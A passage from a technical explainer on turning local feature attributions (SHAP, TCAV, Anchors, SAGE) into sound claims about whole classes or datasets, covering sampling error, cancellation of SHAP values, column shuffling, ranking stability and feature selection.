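A global score requires computing a full local explanation for each instance it includes. Even SP-LIME, which chooses only a few instances, has to explain every candidate first.

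Explaining a random sample takes less computation than explaining every instance. The standard error of an average depends on the sample size, not the size of the dataset. If a feature's absolute SHAP values have a standard deviation of 0.1, a sample of 400 instances gives a standard error of 0.005, whether the dataset has 10,000 rows or 10 million. Seppäläinen and colleagues also found that a random sample of 500 explanations was enough to choose from.

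Making each explanation less accurate is riskier. Random errors in signed scores cancel over many instances, but errors in absolute values don't. If a feature's true SHAP values are all zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, its mean absolute SHAP will be about 0.04, however many instances the user explains. Unimportant features then look more important than they are. (TreeSHAP avoids this problem because its values are exact.)

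SAGE averages signed changes in the loss, so its errors cancel. It can therefore use a new random instance for each random ordering of the features, and it never needs to explain any single instance accurately. Covert and colleagues found that getting the same values by averaging local explanations took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations. Their program estimates its error as it runs and can stop when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest SAGE values.

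A user who wants only the top 20 words can save more by not scoring the rest accurately. Mor and colleagues report that the released version of Anchors took almost two days to process 10,000 documents, and that improving the code cut this to a little over an hour. They then made several changes to the method:

- **Early results:** the program keeps a list of the best words so far, which the user can read at any time.
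- **Skipping words:** it ignores a word that couldn't reach the list even if every remaining occurrence were an anchor. This saves 30% to 40% of the running time.
- **Looser tests:** it needs less evidence to decide whether a word is an anchor, since occasional mistakes matter less in a total over many documents.

These and other changes made the calculation up to 30 times faster. The faster version's top 20 usually shared about 80% of its words with the original list, and removing its words usually changed the predictions slightly less than removing the original ones.

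Checking a finished list of a class's top words takes far fewer evaluations than producing it. "Classic" was among the top words for one class of toy reviews, so Mor and colleagues added the sentence "This store contained classic games" to every review of the opposite class. The classifier's accuracy fell by 52%, but it didn't fall when they replaced "classic" with "board".

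## When do statements about a whole class or dataset fail, and how can they be made sound?

An average of local explanations can mislead even if every explanation in it is accurate. A feature's mean absolute SHAP can be zero although the model depends on that feature, and a ranking of features can change when a developer retrains the model on the same data. Both problems have remedies, but each remedy supports only certain claims. Some researchers think questions about a whole class need a different kind of method.

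### The objection from images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) object in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that an explanation of one picture describes only that picture. To learn what a model uses to recognize a whole class, people have to go through the explanations one by one and form their own impression. If the explanations of two cat photographs both highlight the ears, one more brightly than the other, neither shows how important ears are for the class "cat". Explanations of two pictures from the same class can also contradict each other, which makes users trust them less.

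Averaging doesn't help much, because a patch has no fixed meaning across photographs. Kim and colleagues instead let the user choose a concept, such as "striped", and test it on every picture in a class. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), has four steps:

1. The user collects pictures that show the concept, and random pictures for comparison. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures.
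2. The network processes both sets, and a linear classifier learns to tell them apart from the activations (the network's intermediate results) in one layer. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. Moving the activations in this direction makes them more like those of striped pictures.
3. For each picture in the class, such as "zebra", the program calculates whether a small move in this direction raises the network's output for that class.
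4. The TCAV score is the share of those pictures for which the output rises.

If the output rises for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.9. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with new random pictures and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In tests of widely used image networks, stripes mattered for zebras and the colour red for fire engines. In another experiment, where they knew roughly what the right answer was, TCAV matched it closely, but people couldn't work it out from saliency maps, which show the importance of each pixel.

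The TCAV score averages results for single pictures, which makes sense because "striped" means the same thing in every picture, wherever the stripes are. But the average can hide differences within the class because it counts only the sign of each result. A concept that strongly raises the output for half the pictures and strongly lowers it for the other half scores 0.5, as if it had no consistent effect, while a concept that raises every output very slightly scores 1. TCAV also requires access to the network's activations, and it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

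A concept vector may not represent what its label suggests. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show that a vector for "striped" may also encode "red", in which case the concept's score mixes the effects of both. The vector may also represent only stripes on one side of the picture. Vectors from different layers affect the network differently, so a concept's score can depend on the layer. In a test on skin cancer images, the choice of comparison pictures substantially changed what a vector meant. Nicolson and colleagues recommend that people who use concept vectors test several layers, compare the vectors of related concepts and check whether location matters.

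### What a collection of accurate explanations can show

The objection is weaker for tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that local explanations are a good basis for global ones. A local explanation can be more faithful to the model because it only has to describe one prediction, and a large collection of them preserves details that a single score per feature would lose. They used TreeSHAP, so their values had no sampling error.

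One model used 79 features to predict the risk of death over 20 years for 14,407 people. Each feature's SHAP values were plotted with one dot per person, instead of showing only their average size. The plots showed that some medical measurements had low average importance but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. These rare large effects always increased the predicted risk.

The individual values also showed differences between groups. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. When Lundberg and colleagues separated out the interaction between age and sex, they found that the difference in risk between men and women was largest at around age 60. A global ranking would show only that age, sex and blood pressure are important.

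They clustered people by their SHAP values instead of their original measurements to find subgroups that nobody had defined in advance. Ordinary clustering has to compare kilograms with years, and it gives weight to features unrelated to the outcome. SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output, and features that hardly affect the prediction hardly affect the clusters. The clustering produced many groups of people with similar predicted risks for similar reasons. The groups reflect how the model makes predictions, so showing that they correspond to different conditions would require separate medical evidence.

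Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of data to predict how long hospital procedures would take, then simulated its use over the next three years. They applied SHAP to the model's error on each procedure, so a positive value meant that a feature had made the prediction worse. Partway through the simulation, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of room 6's contributions to the error clearly showed when it began. Using the same kind of plot, they also found a real, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's records.

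This is good evidence that local values can contain information that a single overall measure hides. But someone still has to look for it among the hospital model's 2,185 features. In that respect, Kim and colleagues' objection also applies to tabular data. A program can reduce the work, though, by testing each feature's contributions for changes over time and showing people only the suspicious ones.

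### A SHAP value of zero at every data point

Aggregating local values can't recover information that they don't contain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model for data arranged in a ring. One feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, even though the model's output depends on that feature. The average is therefore also zero, however many of these points it includes.

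A version with four data points shows how this can happen. The points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally common, and the model computes

f = x₁ · (1 − 4x₂²)

On these four points, the output always equals x₁, because x₂ is zero whenever x₁ isn't. But the SHAP values give all the credit to x₂:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
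| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the point (1, 0), the program starts from the average output with no features known, which is 0. If x₁ comes first, the program fixes it at 1 and draws x₂ from the data. Half of the draws give x₂ = 0 and an output of 1, and the other half give x₂ = 1 or −1 and an output of −3. The average output is then −1, so x₁ contributes −1. If x₂ comes first, the average output stays at 0, and adding x₁ raises it to 1, so x₁ contributes +1. The contributions of x₁ in the two orders average to 0.

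The cancellation comes from the outputs of −3 at points like (1, 1), which are not in the data. Training does little to determine a model's output at such points, so it could be almost anything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this freedom to find their examples automatically. Because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find outputs that make one feature's SHAP values zero on the ring while maximising the feature's effect there.

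The example shows only that cancellation is possible. Exact cancellation at every data point would be very unlikely unless someone designed the model to produce it. Partial cancellation, which makes a feature look less important than it is, seems much more likely.

Conditional SHAP would give x₁ all the credit at every point here, but a high conditional score doesn't prove that the model uses a feature.

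### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps interventional SHAP. The user first shuffles each column of the table separately, so that each column keeps its values but in a different order. The user then runs SHAP with the shuffled table as both the background data and the instances to explain. This requires no change to the SHAP software and no extra model evaluations.

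In the four-point example, shuffling a large dataset produces all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1. At (1, 1), the SHAP value of x₁ is −2. A quarter of the shuffled rows are corners like this one, where the SHAP value of x₁ is 2 or −2. It is 0 in the other rows, so the mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ rises from 0 to 1/2.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of feature values that shuffling can produce if and only if the model ignores the feature on all of those combinations. The combinations include the real rows, so if all the SHAP values are zero, it is safe to discard the feature. In outline, a SHAP value of zero means that coalitions with the feature have the same weighted average output as coalitions without it. The average without the feature can't depend on the feature's value, so the average with it can't either. The paper proves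 that this is possible only if the model's own output doesn't depend on the feature. The proof uses the averages to work out how the model behaves, so it needs them for every combination.

In practice, a score is rarely exactly zero. A second theorem covers models whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, there is a function that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

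average squared difference from the model < d² · ε

where the average is over the shuffled distribution and d is the number of features. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error. It doesn't require KernelSHAP's estimates to be close to the true Shapley values.

The factor d² allows for the worst case. A feature that matters only through an interaction among all d features gets 1/d of the interaction's effect, so its SHAP values can be d times smaller than its influence on the output. The guarantee is therefore weak when there are many features. With 20 features and a score of 0.001, the limit is 400 × 0.001 = 0.4. Always predicting 1/2 would do better, since its squared error can't exceed 0.25. Guaranteeing an average squared difference below 0.01 would require a score of 0.000025 or less. But the worst case may be far from typical. If no interaction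 involved more than two features, the same reasoning would give a factor of 4, and a score of 0.001 would guarantee an average squared difference below 0.004.

The guarantee also concerns the shuffled rows. In a table with many correlated columns, realistic rows may be a tiny share of them, so a small average difference over the shuffled rows is compatible with a large one on real data. (This problem doesn't arise if the SHAP values are exactly zero everywhere.)

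A high score doesn't prove that a feature is needed to reproduce the model's predictions, either. In the four-point example, x₂ also has a mean absolute SHAP of 1/2 after shuffling, although x₁ alone reproduces every prediction on the real data. Shuffling makes it safer to call a feature unimportant but doesn't make the ranking of the important features more meaningful.

### How certain is a ranking?

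A chart of mean absolute SHAP values usually doesn't show how much those values might vary. The easiest uncertainty to measure comes from the choice of instances. For example, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) resampled its test set 2,000 times to calculate 95% confidence intervals for each model's ten most important features. These intervals show how much the scores might change with a different sample of instances. Because they are calculated for a fixed model, they can be narrow even if retraining would reverse the ranking.

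Retraining a model often changes the middle of its feature ranking most. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared 100 models of credit card default. One feature ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, while features in the middle of the ranking changed position much more. *The Attribution Impossibility* found unstable rankings on 68% of 77 public datasets. Its example is a credit model that uses two strongly correlated features, income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 training runs, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the ratio first the other half.

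If the remedy is to average the scores over several trained models, the same paper estimates that the number needed to put two features in order is about

2.71 · (σ/Δ)²

Here Δ is the true difference between the features' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across training runs. If the noise is normally distributed, 11 models are enough to limit the chance of getting the order wrong to 5% when σ is twice Δ, but it takes 271 when σ is ten times Δ. If the true difference is zero, no number of models is enough, and the features should be reported as tied.

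*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) estimates, without retraining the model, how robust a feature ranking is. It lets a tree's leaf outputs vary within limits and calculates the resulting range of each SHAP value. If one feature's lowest possible value is above another's highest, their order is certain within those limits. If the order of some pairs remains uncertain, the method can still divide the features into tiers, such as a top group whose members have no definite order. But it varies only the leaf outputs, whereas retraining can also change which features the tree splits on.

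Scientists often want to draw conclusions about the population rather than about one trained model. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) therefore defines SHAP values for the true average outcome among people with given features. Averaging a trained model's SHAP values gives a biased estimate of a feature's importance in the population, because the model's errors carry over. As the dataset grows, these errors usually shrink too slowly for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid.

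The method adds correction terms that remove most of the bias. The absolute value also has a sharp corner at zero, where the usual theory doesn't apply, so the method replaces it with a smooth curve that gets closer to the absolute value as the amount of data increases. The intervals are valid only under certain assumptions. One of these generally fails if mixing values from different rows can create impossible combinations, so the intervals can't be used for data like the ring.

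### Importance without direction

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the ranking with a table that includes direction and uncertainty. The procedure selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP, then fits a linear formula of those features alone to the model's outputs. For each feature, the table gives the SHAP score, the coefficient, a confidence interval and a p-value. It also reports how well the formula fits the outputs (its fidelity) and how much the coefficients change when the instances are resampled.

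The paper proves that importance and direction can disagree. A simple case is the model

f = x₁² − 1 + x₂

where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.97 and 0.80, so x₁ ranks first. But its linear coefficient is zero, because high and low values of x₁ both raise the output. The table would also show that the formula accounts for only a third of the variation in the outputs. A reader would then know not to interpret the coefficient of zero as a lack of effect.

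The fidelity figure can also reveal some failures of the SHAP ranking. In the four-point example, a table limited to the top-ranked feature would include only x₂ and have zero fidelity, whereas a formula using x₁ would fit perfectly.

The confidence intervals are less reliable than they look because they don't account for the features having been selected with SHAP on the same data. They also apply to only one trained model, and retraining could change both the selected features and the coefficients. The coefficients aren't causal effects.

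### Why a high score is not a reason to keep a feature

Mean absolute SHAP is also a popular way to choose which features to keep when training a new model. *MinShap* (2026) points out that people usually rank the features and pick a cut-off by hand, with no formal statistical guarantee. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses toy examples to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the goal of feature selection.

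Keeping the columns with the highest Shapley values can fail to give the most accurate model, even if the values measure accuracy directly. Suppose columns A and B are copies, either one improves a model's accuracy by 14 percentage points, and an unrelated column C adds another 6. A and B must share the 14 points equally, so the Shapley values are 7, 7 and 6. Keeping the top two columns, A and B, improves accuracy by only 14 points, while keeping A and C would improve it by 20.

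*Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether importance should depend on every possible smaller model. A user deciding whether to drop a column from a model needs to know how dropping it would affect that model. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) answers this more directly by comparing the prediction error with and without the column. MinShap takes the smallest of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. In the example, A contributes nothing once B is present, so A's MinShap score is 0, and C's is 6.

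B's score is also 0, and LOCO gives the same result for both copies. Each column is redundant as long as the other remains, but removing both would lose all 14 points. Removing one column at a time and recalculating the scores after each removal avoids this loss.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend their shuffled version as a first choice for selecting features, because better methods exist. They say that scientists who mention using SHAP for this purpose are generally cautious about it, and mostly use the scores to choose features for further study. This is reasonable, since a mistake only leads to some extra investigation.

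### Which evidence supports which claim?

"This feature is important" can mean several things. In the medical dataset with the revealing patient ID numbers, a model could use the ID number, predict the test data more accurately because of it, and consistently give higher risks to patients with certain numbers. All three statements would be true, yet the ID number has no effect on anyone's health. The claims need different kinds of evidence:

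| Claim | Suitable evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature | The output changes when only that feature changes | The change may occur only for unrealistic inputs |
| The model doesn't use the feature | SHAP values of zero after shuffling the columns | A small average guarantees little if there are many features |
| The feature improves accuracy | SAGE, or the error after retraining without the feature | Correlated features can share or hide the improvement |
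| The feature pushes predictions towards a class | SHAP values plotted against the feature's values, or TCAV for a visual concept | The direction may differ between subgroups |
| The feature matters in the world | An experiment, or a causal analysis with stated assumptions | Explanations of a model can only suggest what to test |

Although the table doesn't include it, the intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues support the claim that a feature is associated with the outcome in the population. This claim is stronger than a statement about one model because it accounts for the model's errors, but it doesn't show that the feature causes the outcome.

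Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions, including the value function and the reference data. For a claim about a whole dataset, readers also need to know which instances the researchers explained and whether they retrained the model. Without knowing whether the model was retrained, they can't tell whether the top feature would still rank first after another training run.
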